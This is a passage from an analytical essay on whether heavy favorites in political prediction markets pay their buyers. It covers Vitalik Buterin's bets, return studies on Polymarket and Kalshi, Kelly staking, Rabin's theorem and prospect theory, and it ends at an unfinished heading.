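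After the election, these contracts stayed near 85 cents for more than a month, and even dipped to 82 while Trump's challenges failed. On December 11 the Supreme Court rejected the attempt to overturn the vote, and the price rose only to 88. Buterin had begun buying heavily in November. He eventually staked $308,249 on more than 367,000 contracts, for a profit of $56,803. He says he did it less for the money than to find out why everyone else wasn't doing it.

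He considered several possible reasons. Augur's software might fail, or Trump's supporters might manipulate the vote that settled the contract. Buyers also had to lock up their money for about two months, and the technology was awkward to use. Or perhaps very few people will take a strange opportunity, even an obvious one.

Buterin at first thought that fear of a failure or an attack explained much of the reluctance to bet, but he changed his mind. Augur sold a contract that paid if the market was declared invalid. It cost less than 2 cents, so anyone who expected an attack to invalidate the market could have made about 50 times their money, yet few people bought it. Buterin also noticed that crypto investors readily put money into untested schemes for returns of 5 to 8 percent a year, so it would have been odd for them to be cautious only about prediction markets. Their confidence was not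 always deserved, however. One bettor staked about $265,000 around the election, mostly on the crypto exchange FTX, and won about $142,000, but FTX went bankrupt two years later while holding its customers' money.

Locking up the money mattered more than Buterin had expected. A profit of $56,803 on $308,249 in about two months is a return of 175 percent a year. But he did not want to sell his ether, Ethereum's currency, in case its price rose, so he borrowed against it. The loan required collateral worth more than three times what he borrowed, which tied up about $1 million. After allowing for a 3 percent chance that Augur would break, he put the return at about 35 percent a year. He still found that attractive, but could see why people used to much larger gains in crypto did not.

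At 95 cents a contract, the same bet on an election that had already taken place would have returned roughly what a savings account pays. Under Buterin's assumptions about collateral and the chance of a breakdown, buying 100 contracts would have tied up $285 for two months to earn an average of $2, or about 4 percent a year.

Buterin points out that Trump's supporters put up only about $60,000 to match his $308,249. He thinks this imbalance also explains why candidates with a small, devoted following and no real chance of winning often trade as high as 5 percent. Someone who wants to correct those prices has to lock up far more money than the candidates' fans do.

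His trades were also hard to make, because even through the best route he found, he could buy only $5,000 to $10,000 worth at a time before the price moved too far against him. He came to think that many intelligent people are too modest and assume that an opportunity nobody else has taken must have something wrong with it. That resembles the fear of trading against better-informed people, but here the public evidence was overwhelming and the fear cost people money.

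Buterin has kept making such bets. He told a meeting in Thailand that he had made $70,000 on Polymarket in 2025 from starting capital of $440,000, according to ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin Profits $70,000 on Polymarket*. That is a return of about 16 percent. His examples included bets that Trump would not win a Nobel Prize and that the dollar would not collapse. His method, as quoted in DL News' *How Vitalik Buterin made $70,000 on Polymarket*, is to find markets in "crazy mode" and bet that "crazy things won't happen".

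A return of 16 percent is about four times what the money would have earned at 4 percent a year, so delay and fees do not make every favorite a bad investment. But Buterin chose markets where he thought fear or excitement had pushed the longshot's price too high, and one good year is little evidence of how often such bets fail. At 95 cents a contract, he would have needed $1.33 million in winning bets to earn $70,000, and a single losing bet of $70,000 would have erased that gain.

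## Whether heavy favorites in political markets pay their buyers

Vitalik Buterin chose his bets carefully, so his profits are a poor guide to what an ordinary buyer of favorites can expect. Trading records are a better guide because they show the price of every trade, and once a market has settled, we can calculate what each purchase would have earned if held until then. The higher the average return on political favorites, the more money a forecaster gives up by refusing to buy them.

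In a market with a favorite–longshot bias, longshots are too expensive and favorites too cheap. Suppose that contracts at 5 cents win 4 percent of the time. Their buyers lose a fifth of their money on average. The people on the other side pay 95 cents and win 96 percent of the time, so they gain about 1 percent. Both prices are off by one cent, but a cent is a fifth of the longshot's price and only about a hundredth of the favorite's. Buyers of longshots can therefore lose heavily while buyers of favorites gain little.

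### Returns on Polymarket

In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) used records of 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026. They compared the price of every purchase in a settled market with its final payoff, as if the buyer had held the contract to the end. Their returns ignore fees and how long the buyer waited. They excluded buyers who traded mostly with a few other accounts, which can be a sign of fake trading. Politics made up $6.74 billion of the remaining $23.67 billion in purchases.

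The two researchers averaged returns mainly in two ways. The first gives every market the same weight, so an obscure local race counts as much as the presidency. The markets with the most betting dominate the second, which pools all the money.

| Purchases on Polymarket | Average across markets | All money pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Political favorites, 90 cents or more | +1.04% | +1.42% |
| Political longshots, under 10 cents | −16.3% | −46.2% |
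| Sports favorites | −0.23% | +0.14% |
| Sports longshots | +2.4% | +18.1% |
| Favorites on all subjects | +0.28% | +0.83% |
| Longshots on all subjects | −6.3% | −19.3% |

In political markets, longshots lost money and favorites made money by both methods, and none of these four results looks like chance. Sports markets don't show this pattern. Sports longshots may even have made money, though the pooled figure is so uncertain that the true average could be a large loss. A third method, which combines related markets (such as those on each candidate in one election) and then counts each event once, changes the overall loss on longshots to a gain of 4.1 percent. Favorites overall earned a small profit by all three methods.

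A return of 1.04 percent on $95 is 99 cents, and a return of 1.42 percent is $1.35. At the top of the statistical margin for the pooled figure, the gain would be $1.88, still less than the $3 that the forecaster in the running example expects. If the lower average holds at 95 cents, political favorites at that price win about 96 percent of the time. That is one point more than the price implies and two points less than the forecaster believes about this particular favorite. A taker's fee on Kalshi and a month's lost interest would use up about two-thirds of the 99-cent gain.

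This translation is rough, because the group covers everything from 90 cents to a dollar. Across all subjects, favorites gained 0.82 cents per contract and 0.83 percent on the money, which puts the average price at around 98 cents. A contract bought at that price can earn at most 2 percent. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe left out purchases at 99 cents or more, the pooled return on favorites rose to 1.73 percent, although the average across markets fell to 0.19 percent. When they counted only purchases at 95 cents or more, the pooled return was 0.56 percent. Political favorites returned more than favorites in most other subjects, but none of these figures is close to the 3.2 percent the forecaster expects.

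### Returns on Kalshi

Longshots did even worse on Kalshi, where Bürgi and colleagues found that buyers of contracts priced at 10 cents or less lost over 60 percent on average after fees. Contracts above 70 cents earned small profits that are unlikely to be due to chance. The paper's figure of 95-cent contracts winning 98 percent of the time is an illustration, not a finding.

Their evidence for politics is weaker than for most subjects. They fitted a straight line relating average profit to price across 26,819 prices of political Yes contracts. A favorite–longshot bias would make this line slope upward. For politics the slope was 0.022, so each extra 10 cents on the price went with about a fifth of a cent more profit, and the margin of error included zero. The prices still failed the overall test of accuracy because the line lay too low, which means Yes contracts cost too much at most prices.

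According to that line, a political Yes contract bought at 95 cents earned about 0.2 cents on average, while a No contract bought at 95 cents, when Yes was at 5 cents, earned about 1.8 cents.

A straight-line fit is only a rough guide at the extremes, but Bartlett and O'Hara also found that political Yes contracts on Kalshi cost about a point too much. Most of the reward for backing political favorites there seems to go to people who bet that something will not happen, so a forecaster who buys Yes on a safe incumbent gets little of it. Betting against a resignation or a coup has paid better, perhaps partly because the buyer is more likely to be trading against someone with inside information.

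Returns also depend on whether the bettor accepts an existing offer, as a taker, or posts one, as a maker. With every contract weighted equally, takers on Kalshi lost an average of 31.5 percent and makers lost 9.6 percent. Much of the difference comes from cheap contracts, which takers bought more often and at worse prices. Makers who paid 50 cents or more earned 2.6 percent.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that in the average Polymarket market, buyers of favorites who posted their own price (makers) earned 0.64 percent, while those who accepted a seller's price (takers) lost 0.46 percent. When the money from all markets was pooled, makers earned 0.82 percent and takers 0.88 percent. Accepting the seller's price seems to reduce returns little in the markets with the most money, presumably because buying and selling prices are close together there. In small markets, it can cost more than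 the gain on the favorite.

Bidding 94 cents instead of paying 95 would save as much as the average gain on political favorites, but only if sellers do not wait for bad news before accepting the bid. To test this, the two researchers checked prices after makers had bought favorites. For purchases they could follow throughout, prices had barely moved after an hour and had risen 0.3 percent after a day. This suggests that sellers were not waiting for bad news, but the researchers could check only contracts that traded again.

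### A measure that suggests larger gains

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, studied calibration, or how closely prices match how often events happen, on both exchanges up to the end of 2025. The results look much more encouraging for people who buy favorites. Le raises the odds implied by prices to the power that best fits the outcomes. A power of 1 means prices need no correction, while a power above 1 means they are too close to 50 percent, so favorites are too cheap and longshots too expensive. In political markets, the power averaged about 1.45 on Polymarket and 1.64 on Kalshi.

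A price of 95 cents implies odds of 19 to 1. Raising those odds to the power of 1.45 gives about 71 to 1, or a probability of 98.6 percent, and raising them to the power of 1.64 gives about 125 to 1, or 99.2 percent. If either adjustment were right, the forecaster who says 98 percent would be too cautious, and a buyer at 95 cents would earn about 4 percent instead of 1 percent.

This clash probably arises partly because Le's figure describes the middle of the price range. Le left out trades below 5 cents and above 95, so the contract in the running example is at the very edge of the data. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also found large errors in the middle. Across all subjects, contracts at 60 to 65 cents won about 7 points more often than their prices implied, but at 95 cents or more the error was never above 1.14 points. Fitting a single power to the whole range extends the large errors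 in the middle to the edges. The calculation also omits the second part of Le's formula, which shifts every estimate toward Yes or No. Le warns that omitting it works only when the shift is close to zero.

Large trades strongly influence Le's averages, and many of them can come from a single election. On Kalshi, the power was 1.19 for trades of one contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100. On the evening of November 5, 2024, contracts on Donald Trump's victory traded near 62 cents and later paid a dollar. Millions of such contracts would make it look as if 62-cent contracts nearly always win, even though they all reflect one election. Le's political trades on Kalshi come from only about 850 separate events. When Le accounted for this, the gap between politics and other subjects shrank by about a third.

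The returns are better evidence for someone deciding whether to buy at 95 cents, because they show what purchases at high prices earned. Le's results support the claim that the bias runs in this direction in politics, but they don't support a profit of 4 percent.

*The knowability of the future*, which covers about one million contracts on four platforms, reports that market prices are highly calibrated. This may be consistent with both studies. Politics made up only 3 percent of the Kalshi markets in Le's data, so an average over all subjects can look accurate even when political prices are inaccurate.

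### Older markets, and whether the gap is closing

Election markets have not always had this bias. As Bürgi and colleagues recount, Joyce Berg and Thomas Rietz found none on the Iowa Electronic Markets, which charged no fees. On the exchange InTrade, Lionel Page and Robert Clemen found that longshots cost too much and favorites too little well ahead of settlement, but that close to settlement the errors were too small to tell from chance. Page and Clemen argued that traders were discounting a distant payment, the effect that Gebele and Matthes later estimated on Polymarket.

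Interest lost while waiting for a market to close cannot explain the bias on Kalshi. Bürgi and his coauthors used only prices from the last ten days before closing, and at 4 percent a year, ten days' interest on 95 cents is about a tenth of a cent. They found the bias even in the last trades before a market closed.

They also see some evidence that it is weakening. Across all subjects, the slope of their line fell from 0.048 in 2024 to 0.021 in the first four months of 2025. But it had been nearly as low in 2022, at 0.023, and then rose again. The fall also affected only favorites on the Yes side. By that line, the average profit on a 95-cent Yes dropped from about 2.8 cents to almost nothing, while the profit on a 95-cent No stayed between 1.5 and 1.8 cents. Kalshi began taking bets on sports in January 2025, so the mix of contracts changed at the same time.

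Later data do not show the gap closing in politics, though they cannot rule it out. Le's data run to December 2025. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's run to March 2026, but their figures for the last few months include only markets that had already settled. Heavier trading does not seem to close the gap either. On Polymarket, favorites returned 1.27 percent in the quarter of the data with the most earlier trading, and less than half a percent in each of the other quarters. None of these studies covers the November 2026 midterm elections.

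### Why favorites stay cheap

One old explanation is that people misjudge small probabilities. Bürgi and colleagues built a model in which traders' opinions vary around an average that is closer to 50 percent than the truth is. The model matched Kalshi's returns well when the average opinion was 9 percent of the way from the truth to 50 percent. An outcome with a true chance of 98 percent then looks like 93.7 percent to the average trader, who would refuse to pay 95 cents for it even though it would be a good bet.

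In this model, people are less sure than they ought to be, which leads them to refuse bets and also makes favorites cheap. This is nearly the reverse of Caplan's theory.

Sports are a problem for this explanation because people who generally misjudge small probabilities should also do so when they bet on football, yet Polymarket's sports markets show no consistent bias. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe add that the errors are largest in the middle of the price range, whereas the theory predicts the largest errors near 0 and 100 percent. Their second objection seems less damaging, because a price near a dollar can be too low by only a few cents. If a contract at 97 cents wins 98 percent of the time, the price is off by only one point but overstates the chance of losing by half.

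People may also know the odds and buy longshots anyway, for the small chance of a big win. If so, one might expect habitual longshot buyers to bear most of the losses. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe looked for accounts that had spent an unusually large share of their money on longshots over six months. The top tenth made 26.6 percent of the next month's longshot purchases, so the habit persists. But they lost 22 percent on those purchases, compared with 20 percent for everyone else. Experienced traders also lost money on longshots.

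Disagreement could lower the price of a favorite even if nobody prefers longshots. When the true chance is 98 percent, an optimist can overestimate it by at most two points, while a pessimist can underestimate it by far more. Le suggests that political markets attract people with strong opposing convictions, whose trades keep prices nearer the middle. However, disagreement alone did not explain makers' results in the model of Bürgi and his coauthors. Without the pull toward 50 percent, the model predicted that makers would do best on cheap contracts, but they actually lost money on them.

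Buterin blamed the amount of money needed to correct a longshot's price. The average longshot on Polymarket cost 1.17 cents, so for every dollar that longshot buyers spent, someone had to hold about $84 on the other side. Even in the busiest tenth of Kalshi's markets, the average market had only about $526,000 in total trading. Bürgi and colleagues suggest that such small markets kept professional investors away. They also suggest that the profits may be just fair pay for the risk, as Samuelson's argument would allow, or that traders had not noticed them.

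If a shortage of cash were the main reason favorites are underpriced, they should return less in the Polymarket events that let traders convert linked positions and free some of their money. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found the opposite, with favorites returning a pooled 1.29 percent in those events and 0.59 percent in the others. The events differ in other ways, so this does not show that freeing cash makes favorites cheaper, but it does not fit the theory. Among near-certain contracts, though, Gebele and Matthes found the pattern the theory predicts.

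### What a price reveals about belief

A price of 95 cents can be a poor guide to the average trader's opinion, as the economist Charles Manski showed with a simple case that Bürgi and colleagues summarize. Suppose that all traders have the same budget, care only about the average payoff and stake everything on the side they think is underpriced. At 95 cents, Yes buyers put up 95 percent of the money and No buyers put up 5 percent. So 95 percent of traders must think that the chance is above 95 percent, and the rest must think that it is below.

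A price of 95 percent doesn't show how far traders' beliefs are above or below it. If the 95 percent majority think the chance is barely above 95 percent and the other 5 percent think it is zero, the average belief is about 90.25 percent. If the majority are certain and the minority put the chance just below 95 percent, the average is about 99.75 percent. In Manski's notation, where *p* is the price, the average belief can lie anywhere between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*².

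Steven Gjerstad, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz in a later paper, showed that the price does equal the average belief if traders have logarithmic utility and their beliefs are spread symmetrically. Xue-Zhong He and Nicolas Treich showed that this result fails for every other utility function in the same family, including the one for the more cautious buyer in the earlier calculations. Bürgi and his coauthors doubt that traders on Kalshi choose their stakes as logarithmic utility requires, because the typical trade is so small.

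Even when the price equals the average belief, that belief can be wrong. A forecaster who wants to defer to the market would do better to check how often similar contracts at that price have won. For political favorites at 95 cents, that rate is probably closer to 96 percent.

### What the averages hide

If contracts at 95 cents win 96 times in 100, one more upset per hundred wipes out the profit. Someone who makes 100 separate, equal bets of this kind has a 21 percent chance of losing money and a 16 percent chance of breaking even.

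Kalshi makers who paid 50 cents or more faced a similar problem. Their returns averaged 2.6 percent, with a standard deviation of 33 percent, nearly 13 times the average. They would need about 640 independent bets for their expected average return to be twice its standard error.

Political favorites tend to lose together, so the records may overstate the returns from buying them. The Polymarket data begin three days after the 2022 US midterms and end before the 2026 midterms, so they include only one nationwide US election. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe account for links between contracts on the same event, but one election night is not enough to show how often favorites lose in many events at once.

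A high win rate does not guarantee a profit either. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, tested a rule of betting against unlikely temperatures in ten cities. In July 2026, the rule's 11,924 bets won 97.8 percent of the time, almost exactly the forecaster's 98 percent. They still lost 0.13 percent before fees, because the contracts cost about as much as they were worth. In the last 12 hours before the day's peak temperature, contracts priced between 75 and 95 cents were much too expensive. The study covers weather rather than political markets, but it shows that some favorites are bad bets even before fees.

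People who make a habit of buying favorites do worse on them than other buyers. Among the accounts that Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe studied, the tenth with the strongest tendency to buy favorites earned 0.25 percent on them in the following month, or 24 cents on $95, while the rest earned 0.88 percent. Experience helped only a little. The most experienced fifth of accounts earned 0.84 percent on favorites, and the least experienced fifth earned 0.60 percent. Among purchases made in the same market and week at nearly the same price, the most experienced buyers did only 0.02 percentage points better than average.

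A forecaster who knows better than the market can expect to earn more than these averages, but such forecasters seem uncommon. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compares prediction markets with poll-based election models. In the national presidential race, every market-based forecast was more accurate than every model. Kalshi was also more accurate than all the models in the state and Senate races, though not in its short-lived markets on House districts.

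The same paper calculates what a trader would have earned by trusting another forecaster over Kalshi and buying one contract a day on the side that forecaster favored. On control of the House, trusting the FiveThirtyEight model would have earned 32 cents per dollar at Kalshi's prices and 40 cents at Polymarket's. Both markets were beatable there, but a single election result decided all of the daily bets.

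To earn an average of $3 instead of $1 on each $95 bet, the forecaster in the running example must pick out favorites that win 98 percent of the time from a group that wins about 96 percent. The forecaster would need nearly 400 settled bets to show that such a record was probably not luck. Bryan Caplan took more than a decade to win 24 bets in a row.

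## Whether dislike of risk can explain refusing a small stake

The average political favorite earns its buyers very little, but a forecaster who really believes that a favorite priced at 95 cents has a 98 percent chance of winning expects to make $3 on a $95 stake. A forecaster who finds the possible loss too frightening can buy ten contracts for $9.50, or one for 95 cents. Dislike of risk explains a complete refusal only if even the smallest of these bets is too risky for the forecaster.

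### Some stake is always small enough

Suppose that someone with wealth *W* buys *n* contracts at price *c* and gives the outcome a probability of *q*. Their expected utility is

*q* · *u*(*W* + *n*(1 − *c*)) + (1 − *q*) · *u*(*W* − *nc*)

If the utility curve is smooth, a tiny stretch of it is almost straight. For the first sliver of a contract, a dollar lost therefore matters as much as a dollar gained, an amount that economists write as *u*′(*W*). Starting from no bet at all, expected utility rises at the rate

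*u*′(*W*) · [*q*(1 − *c*) − (1 − *q*)*c*] = *u*′(*W*) · (*q* − *c*)

This is positive whenever *q* is greater than *c*, however cautious the person is. The average gain grows in proportion to the stake, but the cost of the risk grows roughly with the square of the stake. Caution therefore limits the size of a good bet but does not rule out a small one.

Dislike of risk limits the stake, but even a very cautious buyer should still buy some contracts. With a bankroll of $10,000 and a belief of 98 percent, a buyer with logarithmic utility should stake $6,000 at 95 cents, and the more cautious buyer from the earlier calculations should stake about $3,650. Someone who scores 10 on Whelan's scale of caution, where logarithmic utility scores 1, should stake about $860, and someone who scores 100 should stake about $90. A person with $10,000 would have to score about 168 to prefer buying nothing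 to buying 100 contracts, and would still want to buy 56.

The result applies only to the first contract a person buys, so it does not cover people who already own many. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for bettors who already hold a position. By that formula, a forecaster with $10,000 who has put $6,000 into the 95-cent contract should buy no more.

The result can also fail when the bet would lose at a bad time. *Market Probabilities are NOT Real Probabilities* gives the example of a candidate whose defeat would hurt the stock market. Someone with most of their savings in stocks might sensibly refuse even one contract on that candidate.

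Finally, hardly anyone will open an account to gain an average of 3 cents on one contract.

### How much to stake

The Kelly stake, which suits a bettor with logarithmic utility, gives an exact size. If the bettor stakes a share *f* of the bankroll, a win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + *f*(1 − *c*)/*c* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. The long-run growth rate per bet is the average logarithm of these two numbers:

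*g* = *q* · ln(1 + *f*(1 − *c*)/*c*) + (1 − *q*) · ln(1 − *f*)

Growth is fastest where a small change in *f* makes no difference to *g*, which happens when

*q*(1 − *c*)(1 − *f*) = (1 − *q*)(*c* + *f*(1 − *c*))

Solving for *f* gives

*f* = (*q* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Morse, in *Fractional Kelly*, derives the same formula from the odds version that gamblers use. To make the formula easy to remember, *Kelly Bet or Update?* describes the stake as rising in a straight line from zero at the break-even probability to the whole bankroll at certainty. If the break-even probability is 95 percent, a belief of 98 percent is three-fifths of the way to certainty, so the stake is 60 percent of the bankroll.

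Before the 2020 presidential election, according to *Never Go Full Kelly*, betting markets gave Joe Biden about a 60 percent chance of winning and the FiveThirtyEight model gave him about 90. Under Kelly's method, anyone who fully trusted the model should have staked three-quarters of their bankroll on him. Few people would dare to bet that much, and Ziemba (2016) counts extremely large bets among the method's drawbacks.

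The next table gives the growth rate per bet at 95 cents for several stakes, depending on the true chance of winning.

| Share of the bankroll staked | True chance 98% | True chance 97% | True chance 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (the Kelly stake for a 98% belief) | +1.21% | +0.27% | −1.63% |
| 30% | +0.82% | +0.45% | −0.30% |
| 15% | +0.45% | +0.28% | −0.07% |
| 0.95% ($95 out of $10,000) | +0.03% | +0.02% | about 0 |

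If the forecaster is right, staking 60 percent makes the bankroll grow by about 1.2 percent per bet. If the true chance is 95 percent, the same stake shrinks the bankroll by about 1.6 percent per bet. Growth stops at a true chance of about 96.7 percent, 1.3 points below the forecaster's estimate, even though each bet still makes money on average at that chance.

Many gamblers therefore stake a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. The mathematician Edward Thorp (2006), writing mainly about blackjack, sports and stocks, calculated that half the Kelly stake keeps three-quarters of the growth when a bankroll changes in small, steady steps. A losing bet on a heavy favorite shrinks the bankroll in one big step, and half the stake then keeps only about two-thirds of the growth. But halving the stake also cuts the damage from a three-point error by more than four-fifths.

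### Doubt about the estimate

When a forecaster's probability changes by one percentage point, the Kelly stake changes by 1/(1 − *c*) percent of the bankroll, which is 2 percent at a price of 50 cents and 20 percent at 95 cents. With a bankroll of $10,000, a forecaster who moves from 98 to 97 percent on the 95-cent contract should cut the stake from $6,000 to $4,000, while one who moves from 53 to 52 percent on the 50-cent contract should cut it from $600 to $400. Both stakes fall by a third, but the first falls by ten times as many dollars.

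Statisticians have proposed corrections for this. Baker and McHale (2013), in *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty*, showed that bettors who work from an estimated probability should shrink their stakes, and found that doing so improved results in simulations and on tennis bets. A rule of thumb in *Never Go Full Kelly*, based on their work, multiplies the Kelly stake by

edge² / (edge² + error²)

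where the error is the standard deviation of the estimate. If the edge is three points and the error is also three, the bettor should stake half the Kelly amount. *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates* (2017) reports that the best returns on Japanese races came from a cautious method that bet much less than the standard formula. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes automated traders on prediction markets that stake only a quarter of the Kelly amount because their probabilities are estimates.

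A reader of *Never Go Full Kelly* objected that a careful forecaster's 98 percent should already include these doubts. The growth formula supports the objection because it depends only on the average probability. Someone who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 97 or 99 percent should stake the same amount as someone who is sure it is 98. *Modified Kelly Fraction*, by Chu, Wu and Swartz, likewise concludes that a bettor who wants the fastest growth should combine the data with prior knowledge and bet the full Kelly stake for the resulting estimate. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) also treats half Kelly on a raw estimate as full Kelly on a corrected one.

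The correction can be large. In an example from Chu and his coauthors, a gambler has won 100 of 180 bets, each of which pays a profit of $90.90 for every $100 staked. Based on that record alone, the Kelly stake is 6.7 percent of the bankroll. It falls to 2.5 percent if the gambler also includes a prior belief that the chances are even, weighted as 100 bets. A political forecaster could make the same correction. Suppose 49 of their 50 "98 percent" predictions came true, and they count the market's estimate of 95 percent as another 100 cases. The combined estimate is 96 percent, which reduces the Kelly stake from 60 percent of the bankroll to 20 percent.

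Doubt can also rule out the bet, depending on what the forecaster would believe if the analysis were worthless. Demski imagines a bettor on horse races who sees a 10 percent chance of a mistake in the math and, to be safe, multiplies every probability by 0.9. That turns 98 percent into 88, well below the 95-cent price. A milder assumption is that the race is a coin toss if the analysis is worthless. That gives 93.2 percent, which is still too low to bet. On the 50-cent contract, the same assumption lowers the probability only from 53 to 52.7 percent and the stake from 6 percent of the bankroll to 5.4. But if the forecaster would use the market price instead, a 10 percent chance of a mistake lowers the stake on the 95-cent contract only from 60 percent of the bankroll to 54.

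When doubt rules out the bet, the forecaster refuses because they no longer believe the outcome is more than 95 percent likely, not because they dislike risk.

### Rabin's theorem

In 2000, the economist Matthew Rabin proved that a curved utility function is a poor explanation for refusing modest bets. One of his examples is a person who, at any level of wealth, refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. If that person maximizes expected utility, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount of money.

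The proof depends on how the value of an extra dollar falls as a person gets richer. Someone who refuses the small bet values the next $110 no more than the last $100 they already have. Because extra dollars never become more valuable, a dollar must lose at least one-eleventh of its value for every $210 of added wealth. After a gain of $10,000, an extra dollar is worth at most about 1 percent of what it was. All possible gains together are therefore worth no more than $2,310 at the dollar's present value. Each further dollar lost hurts more, so a loss well below $2,310 outweighs any gain. Rabin's more exact calculation puts that loss at $1,000.

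The same method gives an even stranger result for the running example. Suppose that someone believes 98 percent but, at any level of wealth, refuses to risk $95 to win $5. Refusing means that

0.98 × (value of the next $5) ≤ 0.02 × (value of the last $95)

A dollar must then lose at least 61 percent of its value to this person with every $100 of added wealth, so all possible gains together are worth at most $163 at the present value of a dollar. This person should therefore refuse an even chance of losing $125 or winning any sum, however large. Nobody behaves like that, so the curve of the person's utility cannot be the reason for refusing the small stake.

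Replying that people do not refuse a bet at every level of wealth helps little here, because refusing it over even a short range implies that the value of a dollar falls steeply. Someone who would refuse the $95 bet at every level of wealth between $10,000 and $11,000 must value a dollar less than one ten-thousandth as much near $11,000 as near $10,000.

*Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (Schechter 2006) summarizes a stronger reply by James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj. They argued that Rabin's problem affects theories in which utility depends on total wealth, but not those in which it depends on income, the amount a bet adds or takes away. If every bet is measured from zero, refusing it at $10,000 and again at $11,000 involves the same part of the utility curve, so the refusals don't imply that an extra dollar is worth less as wealth rises. A forecaster with this kind of utility can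 refuse the $95 bet without absurd results, but if the curve is smooth at zero, they should still accept a small enough version of it.

Abandoning expected utility is not enough either. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, showed that arguments similar to Rabin's apply to many alternative theories. Rabin suspected that people refuse small stakes mainly because of loss aversion.

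### Prospect theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made loss aversion part of prospect theory, which describes how people choose rather than how they should. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated its formulas from the choices of 25 graduate students. A gain of *x* dollars has the value *x*^0.88, and a loss of *x* dollars has the value −2.25 · *x*^0.88. People also replace each probability *p* with a decision weight:

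*w*(*p*) = *p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)^(1/*k*)

Here *k* is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For the forecaster who could buy 100 contracts at 95 cents, the steps are:

- The value of winning $5 is 5^0.88, or 4.12.
- The value of losing $95 is −2.25 × 95^0.88, or −123.8.
- The weight on the 98 percent chance of winning is 0.871.
- The weight on the 2 percent chance of losing is 0.0624.

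The bet is therefore worth

0.871 × 4.12 − 0.0624 × 123.8 ≈ 3.59 − 7.72 ≈ −4.1

The forecaster refuses, although the average gain is $3. In this theory, the bet is about as unattractive as losing $2 for certain. This result requires both loss aversion and the decision weights.

| Assumptions | Winning side | Losing side | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion and decision weights | 3.59 | −7.72 | −4.1 |
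| Loss aversion with true probabilities | 4.04 | −2.48 | +1.6 |
| Decision weights without loss aversion | 3.59 | −3.43 | +0.2 |

Under prospect theory with these numbers, a forecaster would refuse the bet at any stake. If the bet is a hundred times smaller, both sides of the calculation shrink by the same factor, so the total stays negative. Under expected utility with a smooth curve, the forecaster would accept a small enough stake.

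The theory also fits the conversations that Caplan described. Under it, someone who is 98 percent confident would bet at even odds but would give odds no longer than about 8 to 1, so they would turn down the 10 to 1 offers that Caplan's readers made without having exaggerated their confidence. A person who cares only about the average payoff would give odds of up to 49 to 1.

However, the theory does not make lopsided bets especially unattractive. With the same numbers, the 50-cent contract on a race the forecaster thinks has a 53 percent chance of going their way is worth −17, about as bad as a certain loss of $10. A loss-averse person who refuses to bet on the favorite should be even more reluctant to take the even bet with the same edge.

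The figure of −4.1 is also uncertain because Tversky and Kahneman found that their formula fitted well only for probabilities between 5 and 95 percent. They warned that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. A forecaster who ignores the 2 percent chance of losing will buy the contract.

### Paying to avoid a small chance of a large loss

In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, a computer displayed a gamble beside a list of sure gains or losses, and students chose between the gamble and each sure amount. They then chose again from a second, narrower list, which was used to find the sum at which they switched. The typical student would accept a sure loss of $8 to avoid a 5 percent chance of losing $100, an average loss of $5. The typical student would also give up $14 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $400, an average loss of $4.

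When the chance of a loss was 10 percent or less, the students chose the safer option 80 percent of the time, though three of them usually preferred to take the risk. When a loss was likely, nearly all of them gambled to avoid it, so they did not simply dislike risk.

The losses were imaginary, and each student received $25 whatever they chose. Tversky and Kahneman defended this by saying that they and other researchers had found little difference between paid and unpaid choices of this kind. The students were also told the odds of each gamble, while a political forecaster has to estimate the odds.

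### Love of risk or misjudged odds

If most bettors disliked risk in the ordinary way, longshots would return more on average than favorites, because they are riskier. At racetracks they return less. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, used records of 6.4 million starts by horses in the United States from 1992 to 2001. Bets at 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61 percent of the money staked, while bets on the favorite in each race lost 5.5 percent.

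Love of risk and a tendency to overestimate small chances explain these figures equally well. To separate the two, Snowberg and Wolfers looked at more complicated bets, such as the exacta, in which the bettor must name the first two horses in order.

Suppose one horse is at 4 to 1 and another is at 9 to 1. Simple bets on the two lose about the same share of the stake on average, so bettors seem to judge both chances equally well. If misjudged odds cause the bias, exactas on these horses should have similar average returns in either order. If love of risk causes it, bettors should accept a worse average return on the less likely order, because it pays more if it wins.

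Snowberg and Wolfers fitted both explanations to simple bets, then used each to predict the prices of more complicated ones. Misjudged odds gave the closer prediction for 58 percent of exactas (bets on the first two horses in order), 54 percent of bets on the first two in either order, and 71 percent of bets on the first three in order. Neither explanation predicted prices well at the longest odds.

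The test works only if bettors judge an exacta in two steps, first the winner and then the runner-up. If they judge the combination as a single event, both explanations predict the same prices. Snowberg and Wolfers also note that what they call misperception could be a preference for certain kinds of gamble. Their evidence counts against the shape of utility as the cause, but does not prove that bettors get the odds wrong.

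The distortion Snowberg and Wolfers found is much weaker than the one in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. Under the formula that fit the racetrack prices, people treat a 98 percent chance as about 97.4 percent, which is still high enough to justify paying 95 cents. This figure is also an extrapolation, because few horses are such heavy favorites. Snowberg and Wolfers also found no clear sign that bettors turn to longshots in the last race of the day to win back their losses, an effect earlier researchers had attributed to loss aversion.

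### Mistake or preference

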